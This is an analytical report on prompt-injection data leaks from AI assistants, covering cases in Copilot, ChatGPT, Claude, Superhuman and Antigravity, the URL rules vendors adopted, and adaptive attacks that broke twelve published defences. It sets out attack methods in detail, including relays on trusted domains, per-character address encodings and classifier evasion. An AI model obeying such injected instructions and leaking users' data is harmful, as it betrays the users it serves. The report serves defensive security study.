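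Superhuman, an email app with an AI assistant, could leak data through a trusted domain that still belonged to Google. Its policy allowed images from docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms, and loading a web address that contains the answers is enough to submit a form. In January 2026 PromptArmor, another security company, sent a test account an email containing hidden instructions. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, the assistant wrote the contents of other messages into such an address and presented it as an image. When the browser tried to load the image, Google Forms worked as designed and saved the contents in a form that the attacker owned. Superhuman treated the report as an urgent incident and fixed the leak.

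Google made a plainer mistake with Antigravity, a programming tool whose AI agents can use a browser. When it came out in November 2025, the default list of sites the browser could open included webhook.site, a service that gives anyone a free address and shows them every request sent to it. PromptArmor hid instructions in tiny type in an online coding guide, and the agent that read the guide sent credentials from the user's project to a webhook.site address.

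Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for working with files on a user's computer, runs code in a virtual machine that can connect only to certain domains, including Anthropic's own. The restriction applies to network connections rather than to a web page, but it rests on the same assumption. In January 2026 PromptArmor planted a document containing the key to an attacker's Anthropic account and instructions to upload the user's files with that key. Cowork sent the files to Anthropic's trusted domain, where they were stored in the attacker's account. Johann Rehberger had described the same attack on an earlier Claude feature in his blog, Embrace The Red, in October 2025, so the weakness was already public when Anthropic released Cowork.

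These mistakes differ in how easily an audit would have caught them. Google only needed to read its own list, and Salesforce only needed to check who owned each domain. Superhuman would have had to know how every product on docs.google.com handles an unexpected request. No list of domains could have solved Anthropic's problem, because legitimate uploads and uploads of stolen data go to the same domain and differ only in the account key.

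In all four products, the allow-list worked as written. A tester who tried unlisted domains would have seen the software block them, but no number of these tests would have shown that data leaked through a listed one.

### The Copilot record

Over 80 Microsoft products are named Copilot, according to Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*. This section covers two of them. The consumer version, which began as Bing Chat, answers questions for anyone and can connect to a personal mailbox. The business version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, reads an employee's email, files, calendar and Teams messages. Researchers have reported leaks from both, and the table lists seven disclosures. ReLeak has three rows because it consists of three leaks that Microsoft patched on different dates.

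| Leak and date | Product | Assumption that failed | Report to fix | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat images, fixed May 2023 | Consumer | Loading an image gives nothing away | Under four months, since Bing Chat launched in February | None reported |
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Business | Trusted domains do not forward requests | About five months | None, according to Microsoft |
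| Reprompt, January 2026 | Consumer | A check that stops a request once will stop it again | About five months | None reported |
| Font loading (CVE-2026-24299), fixed March 2026 | Business | Limits on images are enough | 140 days | None reported |
| SearchLeak, June 2026 | Business | Bing does not forward requests, and the reply is cleaned before the browser acts on it | Report date not public | None reported |
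| CoSnitch, August 2026 | Consumer | The user starts every request for connected data | About eight months | None seen by its finders |
| ReLeak, Bing images, December 2026 | Business | Bing does not forward requests | 12 to 16 weeks | None known to its finders |
| ReLeak, generated files, December 2026 | Business | Nothing fetches an address inside a saved file | 12 to 15 weeks | None known to its finders |
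| ReLeak, code interpreter, December 2026 | Business | The sandbox has no network access | 4 to 7 weeks | None known to its finders |

The table leaves out at least two other leaks from the business version. Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability* describes one that Adam Logue found, in which a malicious spreadsheet made Copilot leak recent emails through a diagram. Lahav (2026), in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, reports that a malicious document let an attacker send Copilot prompts and read each answer before choosing the next prompt.

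### Trusted servers that forward requests

EchoLeak is the clearest example of how data can escape even while a policy is enforced. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that an outsider only had to send an employee one email. When the employee later asked Copilot about a work topic, Copilot retrieved the email along with other documents and followed the email's instructions.

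Microsoft had several defences against the attack. A classifier checked for injected instructions, but Ravia's team evaded it by phrasing theirs as advice to the human recipient and never mentioning an AI. Another step removed links to outside websites, but it recognised only one of Markdown's link formats. The remaining defence was the Content Security Policy, which would have stopped the browser from contacting the attacker's server.

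Ravia printed the policy's image list, which had 29 distinct entries, 11 of them wildcards. The team searched the listed domains for a server that would forward a request. One wildcard covered every SharePoint site, including any site an attacker set up, and SharePoint had a feature that fetched outside content. This route worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams feature also fetched outside content, but didn't require an invitation. The browser requested an image through Teams, which then fetched it from the attacker's server using an address that contained the stolen data.

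Bing was also on the printed list. A year later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) showed that Bing's search-by-image feature would forward data in the same way, since it fetches a picture from whatever address it receives. The victim had to click once, on a link to Microsoft's own website that carried instructions in its search box. Copilot converted risky formatting in its replies to harmless text, but only after it had finished writing. The browser displayed each reply as it arrived, so it had already sent the image request by then.

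Microsoft fixed SearchLeak in early June 2026, according to Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824*. By 20 August, researchers at the security company Cato, where Ravia's team now works, had reported another leak through Bing images. Simonovich (2026) disclosed it on 3 December in *ReLeak*, along with two other leaks. Antipov (2026), in the Russian article *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, notes that the new attack resembles SearchLeak but needed no click. Bing could therefore still pass data to an attacker after the June fix.

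Varonis advises companies to treat any listed domain as a possible leak if its servers fetch addresses that users supply. An engineer can check this for each entry, so it is a more useful test than whether a domain is trustworthy. The test would have flagged Teams, SharePoint and Bing, but not Google Forms, which stores data without forwarding it.

### Requests outside the image list

Other attacks on Copilot did not need a talkative server on the image list, because the list did not apply to them.

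In autumn 2025 Rehberger noticed that business Copilot had begun displaying small web pages inside the chat. Microsoft removed image elements from these pages, so he asked Copilot to write a page that loaded an outside resource in as many ways as possible. Copilot found that a style sheet could request a background image, but the list of trusted image domains still restricted such requests. With Copilot's help, he then found that a style sheet could also request a font. The list for fonts was looser, and the request reached his server. Embrace The Red adds that the policy containing these lists varied between Word, Excel, SharePoint and the main chat, and that some entries seemed to contain individual employees' usernames. The post concludes that such a policy is "not a reliable security boundary" in Copilot.

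A browser policy also has no effect on requests made by a vendor's own servers. Consumer Copilot can fetch a web page to summarise it, and Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes how an attacker could use this to send out data from a connected Gmail account. The victim clicks a link to Copilot, which runs the attacker's instructions as soon as the page loads. Copilot then looks up the data, adds it to a URL and fetches that URL. Copilot was built on the assumption that only the user would ask it to search their mailbox.

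Reprompt attacked the same product and also needed a single click. Varonis says the attack got past Copilot's protections "just by asking twice". Its finders write on the Cloud Security Alliance's site that, after the click, Copilot received further instructions from the attacker's server. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reports that the theft continued after the user closed the chat.

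The remaining ReLeak attacks used abilities that Microsoft had given the business version. Copilot can save Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files, and an injected instruction could make it save a file with a link containing private data. Microsoft's servers process new files in the background and followed the link. Antipov reports that in Cato's tests this happened between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file. Copilot can also run short programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that Microsoft's documentation describes as having no network traffic in or out. Cato's researchers broke the isolation and sent data directly to an outside server.

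The sandbox claim of "no network traffic" was the most precise in the Copilot record, because a single observed packet would refute it. Microsoft fixed the sandbox leak faster than the other two. The image policy never came with a comparable promise about where data could end up.

### How much "no known exploitation" shows

Nobody has reported criminals using any of the leaks in the table. This is less reassuring if such use would have been hard to notice.

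Suppose a security officer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that attackers used a particular leak. If an attack would have had a 90% chance of coming to light, then hearing of none should lower her estimate to about 1.1%:

0.1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.011

If an attack would have had only a 20% chance of coming to light, the same silence lowers it to just 8.2%.

Victims probably had little chance of noticing the theft. Varonis says that on the network, it looked like any other page that Copilot fetches. Microsoft was better placed to detect it, because the data in most of these attacks passed through its servers and it knew what to search for once it had the report. Ravia says Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak had affected no customers. For ReLeak, Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, reports that Cato knows of no affected customers,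 which is weaker evidence because Cato cannot see most of Microsoft's traffic.

Severity scores are no better a guide to whether Copilot was becoming safer. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored SearchLeak at 6.5 out of 10, while its score in the US vulnerability database was 7.5. Microsoft counted the victim's click as a mitigating factor, whereas the database score was based on the attack needing no action from the victim. The score for the ReLeak sandbox flaw rose from 7.4 to 8.6 after a reassessment. Differences this large would hide any gradual trend in so short a list.

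### Variants and new channels

Repeated leaks through the same unrepaired opening would suggest poor patching, whereas leaks through different openings would mean the problem lay in how the designers pictured the attack. Accounts of EchoLeak show how hard it is to tell which happened at Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, call it the first real-world attack of its kind on a deployed system, while Willison (2025) calls it an "extended variant" of attacks already seen in a dozen products. They are describing different parts of the attack. Getting in through an email that needed no click was new, but sending stolen data out inside an address was an established method.

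The question here is whether data can leave, so it is better to sort the leaks by how the data got out. Sorted that way, three of the nine leaks in the table are variants of earlier ones. SearchLeak replaced EchoLeak's Teams relay with Bing, and ReLeak used Bing again. CoSnitch, like Reprompt, made consumer Copilot itself contact the attacker's server. Each of the other six used a channel that no earlier entry had used: an ordinary image, a relay on a trusted domain, a page fetch by Copilot, a font, a saved file and a program in the sandbox.

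That count depends on how broadly one defines a channel. All nine leaks also fit a single description, in which a component sends a request to an address, injected text can influence the request, and an outsider can see what arrives. Under that description, Microsoft's nine leaks since 2023 count as one leak with eight variants.

The broad description is more useful to a defender because it can guide a search. An engineer could list every component of Copilot that sends requests, then check who can influence each request and who can see it. The list would include the font loader, Bing's image search, the web fetcher and the program that processes new files. Such a description is easy to write after the leaks, and this one omits channels that involve no request, such as the time a reply takes. But it doesn't depend on details that only became known in 2026. Willison's three conditions for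 data theft already included an ability to communicate externally, and the remaining work was to list the places where Copilot had it.

### Do patches make the attack more expensive?

Part of the case for patching is that it makes attacks harder. In 2023 an attacker needed only to make Bing Chat display an image. By 2025 Ravia's team had to get past an injection classifier, a link remover and a browser policy, and had to search Microsoft's domains for a relay. Microsoft also made its fixes on its own servers, so they reached every customer without anyone installing anything. From EchoLeak onwards, it finished each fix before the full account appeared or at about the same time, so the published method would no longer have worked for a criminal who copied it.

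This helps against imitators. Against an attacker who does original research, the benefit depends on which other routes are open. If the open routes would cost c₁, c₂, …, cₙ to find and use, a sensible attacker pays

C = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ).

Closing a route raises C only if that route took the least work and every other route takes more. If three routes take 5, 5 and 8 days of work, closing one of the five-day routes leaves C unchanged. If a new feature then opens a three-day route, the attacker's job becomes easier than it was before the patch.

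The dates suggest that several routes were often open at once. The Next Web recounts that Microsoft patched Reprompt in January 2026, five months after the report. But in December Varonis had reported CoSnitch, which affected the same product, also needed a single click, and stayed open until 18 August. The January patch probably made little difference to an attacker who knew both.

Across the two products, there was always at least one reported and unpatched way for data to leave a Microsoft Copilot product for about fifteen months. Reprompt was open from August 2025 to January 2026, the font leak from 16 October to 5 March, CoSnitch from December to 18 August, and at least one ReLeak flaw from 29 July to 15 November.

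Attacks with more steps are not necessarily harder to find, either. Rehberger got the idea for the style-sheet routes from Copilot. The researchers who found CoSnitch learned of an undocumented setting from a Copilot reply explaining why their attack could not work. Cato's researchers directed AI agents that wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. The hours spent finding each new leak would be a better measure of an attacker's effort than the number of steps in the attack. If AI agents do more of the work, that effort could fall even as Microsoft adds defences.

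A different argument for patching is that a product contains a limited number of flaws, so each fix leaves fewer to find. There is evidence for this in some software. In 2006 Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter studied seven and a half years of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual effort into security. They separated flaws in the original code from flaws that later changes introduced, and found strong evidence that reports of flaws in the original code were becoming rarer. The decline was slow, and half of those flaws took at least 2.6 years to find.

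The same separation gives a less encouraging picture of Copilot. Bing had been on the image list since at least June 2025, and researchers found two leaks through it in 2026, so the older parts of the product were still yielding new leaks. New features also created openings. Rehberger first saw the web-page preview in September or October 2025 and reported a leak through it on 16 October. When a product keeps gaining ways to send requests, a falling rate of discovery would be weak evidence that its defences work, unless the count covered only its older parts.

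The table has one entry from 2023, one from 2025 and seven from 2026, but this increase doesn't prove that Copilot is getting worse, because more researchers are now looking, with better tools. Varonis and Cato both sell security products and gain publicity from what they find. The table also leaves out any leaks that criminals found and kept to themselves.

The record of leaks disproves some specific claims, such as the one about the sandbox, and makes it likely that someone will find another leak, but it does not show how many remain. Faisal quotes Cato's verdict that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak, which is fair judging by the channels. Microsoft closed individual routes, some of them quickly, but neither its image policy nor its patches specified which requests could carry data and to whom. Without such a rule, an engineer reviewing the next Copilot feature has nothing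 to check it against.

As a partial remedy, Embrace The Red proposes checking the exact address an assistant opens, as Google and OpenAI do, instead of only its domain. A domain is too broad to trust as a whole. For example, the Bing logo and the Bing relay have the same domain but different addresses.

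## Rules on which web addresses ChatGPT and Claude may open

OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted rules about the exact address an assistant opens. Roughly, ChatGPT may open an address by itself only if the address was already public, and Claude may open one only if Claude did not make it up. Each rule stops an assistant from adding a password to the end of an attacker's address but still lets it choose between two complete addresses, and researchers have repeatedly used such choices to get data out.

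### The undocumented check in ChatGPT

In April 2023 Johann Rehberger told OpenAI that ChatGPT would load images from addresses containing private data. OpenAI's first defence, described in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, appeared that December. When a reply contained an image, the ChatGPT web page sent the image's address to a service called url_safe on OpenAI's servers, and loaded the image only if the service returned "safe". OpenAI did not publish how the service decided which addresses were safe. The ChatGPT iPhone app did not yet use the check.

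Rehberger tried 36 image addresses on his own website, one for each letter and digit, and url_safe accepted nine of them. He could not see why it accepted the image for "a" but rejected the one for "d". He sent himself the word "hi" by having ChatGPT load one image per letter.

Because OpenAI kept the rule secret, outsiders could not tell whether accepting the "a" image was a mistake. Secrecy may have slowed some attackers, but researchers worked out parts of the rule by trial and error. Rehberger found that url_safe accepted addresses on windows.net, where any Microsoft customer can rent storage and read the log of requests to it. He reported this and other bypasses in October 2024. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* describes how he used windows.net to extract a user's chat history in 2025, after asking OpenAI several times about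 a fix and receiving no update. He urged the company to publish its list of safe domains. OpenAI tightened url_safe around August 2025.

Like the leaks from Microsoft Copilot, these bypasses relied on trusted domains. *HackedGPT* (2025), by the security company Tenable, describes another bypass, which worked because url_safe always accepted bing.com. Bing gives each page in its search results a tracking link on bing.com that redirects the visitor to the page. Nobody can alter these links, so Tenable's researchers could not attach stolen data to one. Instead, they got Bing to index a separate page for every letter of the alphabet and had ChatGPT spell out the data by displaying the matching links in order. All the addresses in this attack existed before the conversation began, a feature that became more important later.

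### Forbidding ChatGPT to edit an address

OpenAI faced a similar problem with addresses that ChatGPT's servers opened without involving the user's browser. In 2025 the security company Radware described in *ShadowLeak* an attack on Deep Research, the ChatGPT feature that reads many sources and writes a report. Instructions in an email caused the agent to encode personal details and add them to a web address. OpenAI responded by restricting ChatGPT to opening addresses exactly as it received them, according to the news report *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*.

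Radware reported a way around this on 26 September 2025. The attacker's email now supplied a complete address for each letter and digit, plus one for spaces, and ChatGPT opened them in the order that spelled out the secret. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the researchers also made a separate set of addresses for each position in the text, so they could restore the order if requests arrived jumbled. On 29 September, Radware sent OpenAI an improved version that it says worked every time. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, 81 days after the first report.

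ChatGPT never changed an address, so it followed the rule against editing, but the rule failed because the attacker had supplied the addresses. Restricting an assistant to a list of addresses limits an attacker only if the attacker cannot add to the list.

After the fix, ChatGPT would open a link from an email only if the link appeared in a well-known public index or the user had typed it into the chat. Pascal Geenens of Radware described guardrails in general as "a quick fix to stop a specific attack". Radware has an interest in that view because it is developing a product to protect AI agents, but the fact that ZombieAgent followed ShadowLeak supports it.

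### Opening only what a crawler has already seen

In January 2026 OpenAI explained a more general rule in a paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, and an accompanying post. The threat model is informal but fairly clear. The attacker can plant instructions in web content and read their own server's log, and a breach is a quiet leak of user-specific data through an address the agent fetches.

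OpenAI describes the rule as follows:

1. A crawler, which is a program that explores the web as a search engine does, records the public addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When an agent is about to open an address automatically, ChatGPT's software looks for that exact address in the crawler's index.
3. If the address is there, the agent opens it.
4. If not, the software either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the address may contain information from the conversation. The user can then decide whether to open it.

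An address that the user types also counts as safe for that conversation, as far as Embrace The Red could tell.

OpenAI rejected a list of trusted domains partly because trusted sites can redirect to untrusted ones. It also worried that a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them. The public-index rule reduces but doesn't eliminate this problem, because new pages may not be in the index yet.

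The reasoning behind the rule is much stronger than anything OpenAI offered for url_safe. Suppose an attacker tells ChatGPT to add Alice's password to an address. The crawler has never seen Alice's conversation, so it is very unlikely to have recorded the resulting address, however persuasive the attacker's instructions are and however he encodes the password. Outsiders can also test the rule. If ChatGPT automatically opens an address that neither the crawler nor the user supplied, the rule has failed.

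But the argument concerns what an address contains, and an attacker can also learn from which address the agent opens. Suppose the attacker publishes a page for each of a company's 1,024 employees and waits for the crawler to record them all. If an injected instruction then makes ChatGPT open the page for its own user, the attacker learns who that user is from that one request. The crawler recorded the addresses independently of the conversation, but ChatGPT used the conversation to choose which one to open.

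According to Embrace The Red, OpenAI acknowledges in its paper that an attacker could use one indexed page per letter, a trick Rehberger described in 2023. Rehberger adds that anyone with a large blog probably has enough indexed pages already, and that an attacker could go much further by teaching the model a code with thousands of addresses. He still considers the rule a significant improvement.

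He also worries that some OpenAI developers will not know about the check and will build features that skip it, as happened with the iPhone app in 2023. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) states that the check covers page visits and bookmarks in its Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research. Each new feature that sends requests has to use the check too.

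### How much a choice of pages reveals

The remaining leak can be measured in bits per fetch. A random password of twelve characters, each a lower-case letter or a digit, holds 12 × log₂ 36, or about 62 bits. With 36 indexed pages to choose from, each fetch can reveal one character, so twelve fetches reveal the whole password. With 1,024 pages, each fetch carries log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, so seven fetches are enough.

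Rehberger suggests making this harder by stopping the agent from opening the same address twice in a session, either with a direct ban or by storing the first response and reusing it. The word "hello" would then arrive without its second "l". ChatGPT may already do something similar. Tenable's researchers noticed that when they asked about a page ChatGPT had already opened, it answered without visiting the page again.

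An attacker can adapt by using a different code. With no repeats, there are 36 choices for the first page, 35 for the second, and so on down to 25 for the twelfth:

log₂(36 × 35 × … × 25) ≈ 59 bits.

This leaves about eight possible passwords, which he could simply try. With a thirteenth fetch, he would not need to guess.

Losing the order of the requests hurts the attacker more, because he then sees only which twelve of the 36 pages the agent opened. There are 1,251,677,700 such sets, so the set he sees gives him about 30 bits and leaves nearly four billion passwords to search. Extra fetches cannot make up the difference, because the agent either opens each of the 36 pages or doesn't, so the whole session can carry at most 36 bits.

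But an attacker can publish more pages, as the last two rows of this table show.

| Pages available | Repeat visits | Order of requests | Fetches | Bits carried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | Allowed | Known | 12 | 62 |
| 1,024 | Allowed | Known | 7 | 70 |
| 36 | Blocked | Known | 12 | 59 |
| 36 | Blocked | Lost | 12 | 30 |
| 1,024 | Blocked | Lost | 8 | 65 |
| 432, one for each character in each position | Blocked | Lost | 12 | 62 |

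An attacker with 1,024 pages needs just one extra fetch if the defence blocks repeats and scrambles the order. The code would be awkward, because the model would have to convert the password into a set of eight page numbers. The last row uses Radware's method, which needs no arithmetic. Each position has its own addresses, so "a" in first place and "a" in fifth place are different pages. The agent never has to repeat a visit, and the addresses reveal the order. The attacker needs 12 × 36 = 432 indexed pages.

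These figures are upper limits that assume the model follows the attacker's code without mistakes. If it had an independent 95% chance of getting each fetch right, it would complete twelve in a row only 54% of the time. The model may also refuse to start. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of fail because its safety training makes the agent refuse. But an attacker whose email fails can send another, and OpenAI also describes a 2025 email attack that worked in half of its tests.

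### Claude and the coffee shop

Anthropic released a tool called web_fetch, which lets Claude read web pages, in September 2025. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, a page for developers, states that Claude may not construct addresses. Claude may open an address only if it has already appeared in the conversation, and the page lists three places where it can have appeared:

- a message from the user;
- the output of a tool that the developer runs;
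- the results of an earlier web search or web fetch.

Ordinary software enforces the rule, so an attacker cannot get around it by persuading Claude to ignore it. On the page, Anthropic warns of a "residual risk" of leaks and advises developers not to use the tool where Claude handles both sensitive data and untrusted content. It also suggests limiting the number of fetches, which the tool does not do by default.

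Willison (2025), a specialist in the subject, pointed out in *Claude API* that developers often paste untrusted text into the user's message, and that the rule would permit any address in that text. But he thought the version in Anthropic's consumer app was sound. "You can't use that tool as a data exfiltration mechanism", he wrote, because it could not open addresses that Claude had constructed.

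Ten months later Ayush Paul used it as one. He built a website for an imaginary coffee shop, with a page that only Claude would receive. The page said Claude had to identify its user by following links letter by letter. Each link led to another page with more links, and Claude's rule allowed all of them because they came from pages it had already fetched. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, reports that Paul extracted the user's name, home city and employer from Claude's memory of earlier conversations.

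The blogger dyb adds in *The Read-Only Lie* that Paul had never told Claude where he grew up. Claude had inferred it from the name of a hackathon at his high school, so a filter that searched outgoing addresses for stored secrets would not have had the city on its list.

Each of Paul's pages offered 27 links, one per letter and one for a hyphen, so each choice carried log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits. dyb estimates that the three facts took about 30 fetches and 143 bits in total. Each address was one character longer than the one before, and the last in each series spelled out the whole answer, so Paul could have read it even if the requests had arrived out of order. A ban on repeat visits would not have helped either, since Claude never visited the same address twice.

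Claude could choose from only 27 new addresses at each step, but ten steps could lead to any of 27¹⁰, or about 206 trillion. The rule stopped Claude from writing an address that ended in Paul's name, but let it reach the same address in ten permitted steps.

Anthropic fixed the flaw by removing web_fetch's ability to follow links in the pages it fetches. It paid Paul no bounty, saying it had already found the problem internally. In August 2026 the Japanese version of Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* page for developers still described Claude as able to open addresses from earlier fetches. The page may have been out of date, or Anthropic may have changed only the consumer app.

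Even where the fix applies, Claude can still open addresses from search results. An attacker who gets enough of his pages into those results can give Claude a choice of addresses to open, much as he could with OpenAI's crawler. Getting pages into search results takes more work than putting 27 links on a page, and the search engine has some control over which pages appear.

### Writing down the attacker's moves

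OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped their assistants from composing addresses, which was how most earlier attacks had sent out data. Neither rule prevented an assistant's choice among permitted addresses from depending on a secret. A written list of what the attacker can do would have exposed this gap before anyone built an attack. For a browsing assistant, the list might be:

1. He can write text that the assistant reads, and the assistant may do whatever the text asks.
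2. He can publish any number of pages, with any links on them, and create new pages on request.
3. He can get his pages into search engines and public indexes.
4. He can see every request that reaches his servers.

As in Dongol's basic definition, a breach occurs if two different secrets would lead to different requests.

An engineer can test a proposed rule by counting the addresses it permits that lead to the attacker's servers. If there are N such addresses at a given moment, the assistant can open any one of them or none, so a single step can carry up to log₂(N + 1) bits. The engineer then has to check whether the attacker can increase N.

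| Rule | How the attacker adds permitted addresses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT opens addresses only as given | He writes them in an email | ZombieAgent, with one address per character |
| ChatGPT opens only indexed addresses automatically | He publishes pages and waits for the crawler | One indexed page per letter, which OpenAI's paper acknowledges |
| Claude opens addresses from earlier results | He puts links on a page that Claude fetches | Paul's coffee shop, with 27 links per page |
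| Claude opens addresses from searches but not from fetched pages | He gets his pages into search results | None among the cases here |

The second move on the list is enough to reveal the flaw in Claude's original rule. Claude may open links from pages it has fetched, so an attacker who can put links on such a page decides how large N is. The engineer could see this without thinking of a coffee shop or a way to persuade Claude to spell.

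Rehberger published the essential trick, sending out single letters through separate addresses, in December 2023, 21 months before Anthropic released web_fetch. A developer who had read his post might have spotted the problem without any formal definition. But Willison, who knew the subject well, judged the consumer app safe in the same post where he quoted the clause about earlier fetches. He was thinking about addresses that Claude might construct, because common attacks worked that way. Starting from a definition of a breach would have directed attention to anything the attacker could observe.

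That definition is hard to satisfy. Even when N is 1, the assistant can reveal one bit by opening the address or leaving it alone. To prevent every leak, N has to be zero, so the assistant can never contact a site an attacker might own. That would rule out ordinary browsing, much as a ban on every leak would rule out Dongol's calendar assistant. A usable rule therefore has to limit which choices may depend on private data or how much data can leave in total.

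dyb proposes letting Claude follow links only on domains that the user has named in the conversation. This would stop a page Claude happened to find from leading it through an alphabet of links, at the cost of an extra confirmation for the user. It would not protect someone who asked Claude about the attacker's site by name. dyb also suggests watching for a run of requests to one site in which each address is a character longer than the last. That would have caught Paul's attack as he built it, but he could have labelled his links with unrelated words of varying length. The detector recognises one way of writing the code, while the count of N stays the same whatever the links are called.

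Another approach is to have something that does not know the secret make the choice. OpenAI had tried a version of this. Tenable found that when ChatGPT opened a page, it passed the job to a separate model that could not see the user's memories or conversation. If an attacker's page took control of that model, the model had nothing private to send. But ChatGPT then read the model's answer, and Tenable's researchers got new instructions into that answer, which ChatGPT followed with full access to the user's data. The separation failed because untrusted text could still reach ChatGPT through the separate model.

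### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI also offers Lockdown Mode, a setting that removes most of the attacker's opportunities to observe a choice. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. In this mode, ChatGPT reads web pages only from copies that OpenAI has already stored. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), "no live network requests leave OpenAI's controlled network" during browsing.

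An injected instruction in a stored page can still make ChatGPT choose page 17 because the user's name starts with Q, but the attacker learns nothing because no request reaches his server. In the terms used above, N is zero for browsing, however many pages he has published. A single live request from a browsing session in Lockdown Mode would be enough to refute the promise.

An auditor would still want to know how OpenAI fills its store of pages. If a request for a missing page made the crawler fetch that page an hour later, the attacker would still see which page was requested. Microsoft's servers leaked data from Copilot in a similar way when they followed links in saved files after the conversation had ended. OpenAI promises not to make live requests, so the auditor would also have to check for delayed ones.

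Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, wrote that Lockdown Mode "looks really good to me". The mode weakens only the third of his three conditions for data theft, the ability to send data out. According to OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, malicious instructions can still reach ChatGPT through stored pages or uploaded files and cause wrong answers.

Lockdown Mode takes away much of what people use an agent for. ChatGPT can't browse live pages, so search results may be old or missing. Deep Research and Agent Mode do not work, and ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary replies. It cannot download files for analysis, and users cannot give network access to programs written in Canvas, its editing workspace. Personal accounts also lose live access to outside services and finance and shopping features. Users can still upload files, generate images and keep ChatGPT's memory. The Next Web's *OpenAI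 adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* calls the trade-off significant.

Data can still leave through apps that administrators of company accounts choose to keep connected, because an app that posts a message or edits a shared document can carry data out just as a web request can. The help page advises administrators not to allow such an action unless they can confirm that an attacker could not see its effects. This advice is close to Dongol's test because it depends on what the attacker observes, not on the app's reputation. But each administrator has to work out who can see every document, channel and calendar that ChatGPT might change.

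OpenAI warns that data might still escape in Lockdown Mode through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques. A user can switch the setting off for a single chat, and it does not affect network access in Codex, the company's coding agent. When OpenAI announced the setting in February, it said that most users did not need it. Those who leave it off get live browsing under the public-index rule, and an attacker with enough indexed pages can still learn something from which ones ChatGPT opens.

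## Twelve published defences tested again by attackers who adapt

OpenAI and Anthropic's rules on web addresses were precise enough that an outsider could look for a permitted address that leaked data. Most published defences against prompt injection aren't specified that precisely. Their designers run a set of known attacks, report a low attack success rate and conclude that the defence works. In October 2025, Milad Nasr of OpenAI and thirteen colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, tested that conclusion for twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, which later appeared at USENIX Security 2026.

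Most of the twelve defences were originally published with attack success rates near zero. Nasr's team broke all twelve, raising the success rate above 90% for most.

### What the defences do

The defences work in four ways:

- Three change the prompt. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it from the user's request. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. RPO adds protective wording that its designers found by optimisation.
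- Three retrain the model. StruQ and MetaSecAlign teach it to ignore instructions in data, and Circuit Breakers teaches it not to produce harmful answers.
- Four are filters that classify text as safe or as an attack: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Two depend on a secret. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a hidden key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats a failure as a sign of injection. MELON runs the assistant twice, once normally and once with a harmless request in place of the user's. If both runs try to take the same action, MELON infers that the incoming text caused it.

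RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop users from obtaining forbidden content, so their results are only indirect evidence about data exfiltration. Nasr's team tested eight of the others on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an assistant uses email, a calendar and similar tools while an attacker controls some of the text it reads. An attack succeeds if the assistant carries out the attacker's task, such as sending a particular email. Only some of these tasks steal data, but an assistant that will send an attacker's email can usually be made to include private data in it.

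The team left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the assistant commits to a plan before it reads anything untrusted, because the attack was guaranteed to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. Five of the fourteen researchers had also helped to design CaMeL.

### Propose, score, revise

Every attack in the study followed the same loop. The attacker proposed a piece of text, submitted it to the defended system, scored the result, and used the best attempts to write the next ones. The team ran this loop in four ways.

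Gradient search uses a model's internal calculations to find small changes to the text that make the answer the attacker wants more likely. It requires access to the model's weights, and the team used it only against RPO.

In the reinforcement learning attack, the attacker was a language model, and training rewarded it for attempts that scored well. It received the part of each defence's paper that explained how the defence worked. It then made five attempts per session and got back the system's output and a score after each one. Each test case had 32 sessions.

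Random search kept a pool of strong and varied attempts. At each step, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote eight new attempts based on a selection from the pool, and another model scored them from 1 to 10. The search could query the defended system up to 800 times per scenario, though it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

The team held a public competition for human red-teamers, with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Competitors wrote attacks by hand and watched the assistant's reasoning and actions as it responded.

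The graded score matters because an attacker who learns only that an attempt failed can't tell how close it came. Against Data Sentinel, the attacking model scored poorly at first, then found a few attempts that partly worked and quickly improved them. In Deep and colleagues' test of an exact-match filter, every attempt scored zero, so the attacker had no such guidance.

An attack's score can also rise without exposing a real weakness. Against StruQ, the attacking model raised its score by repeating a string many times. The researchers therefore recommend reading the attacks as well as counting them.

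### Success rates before and after

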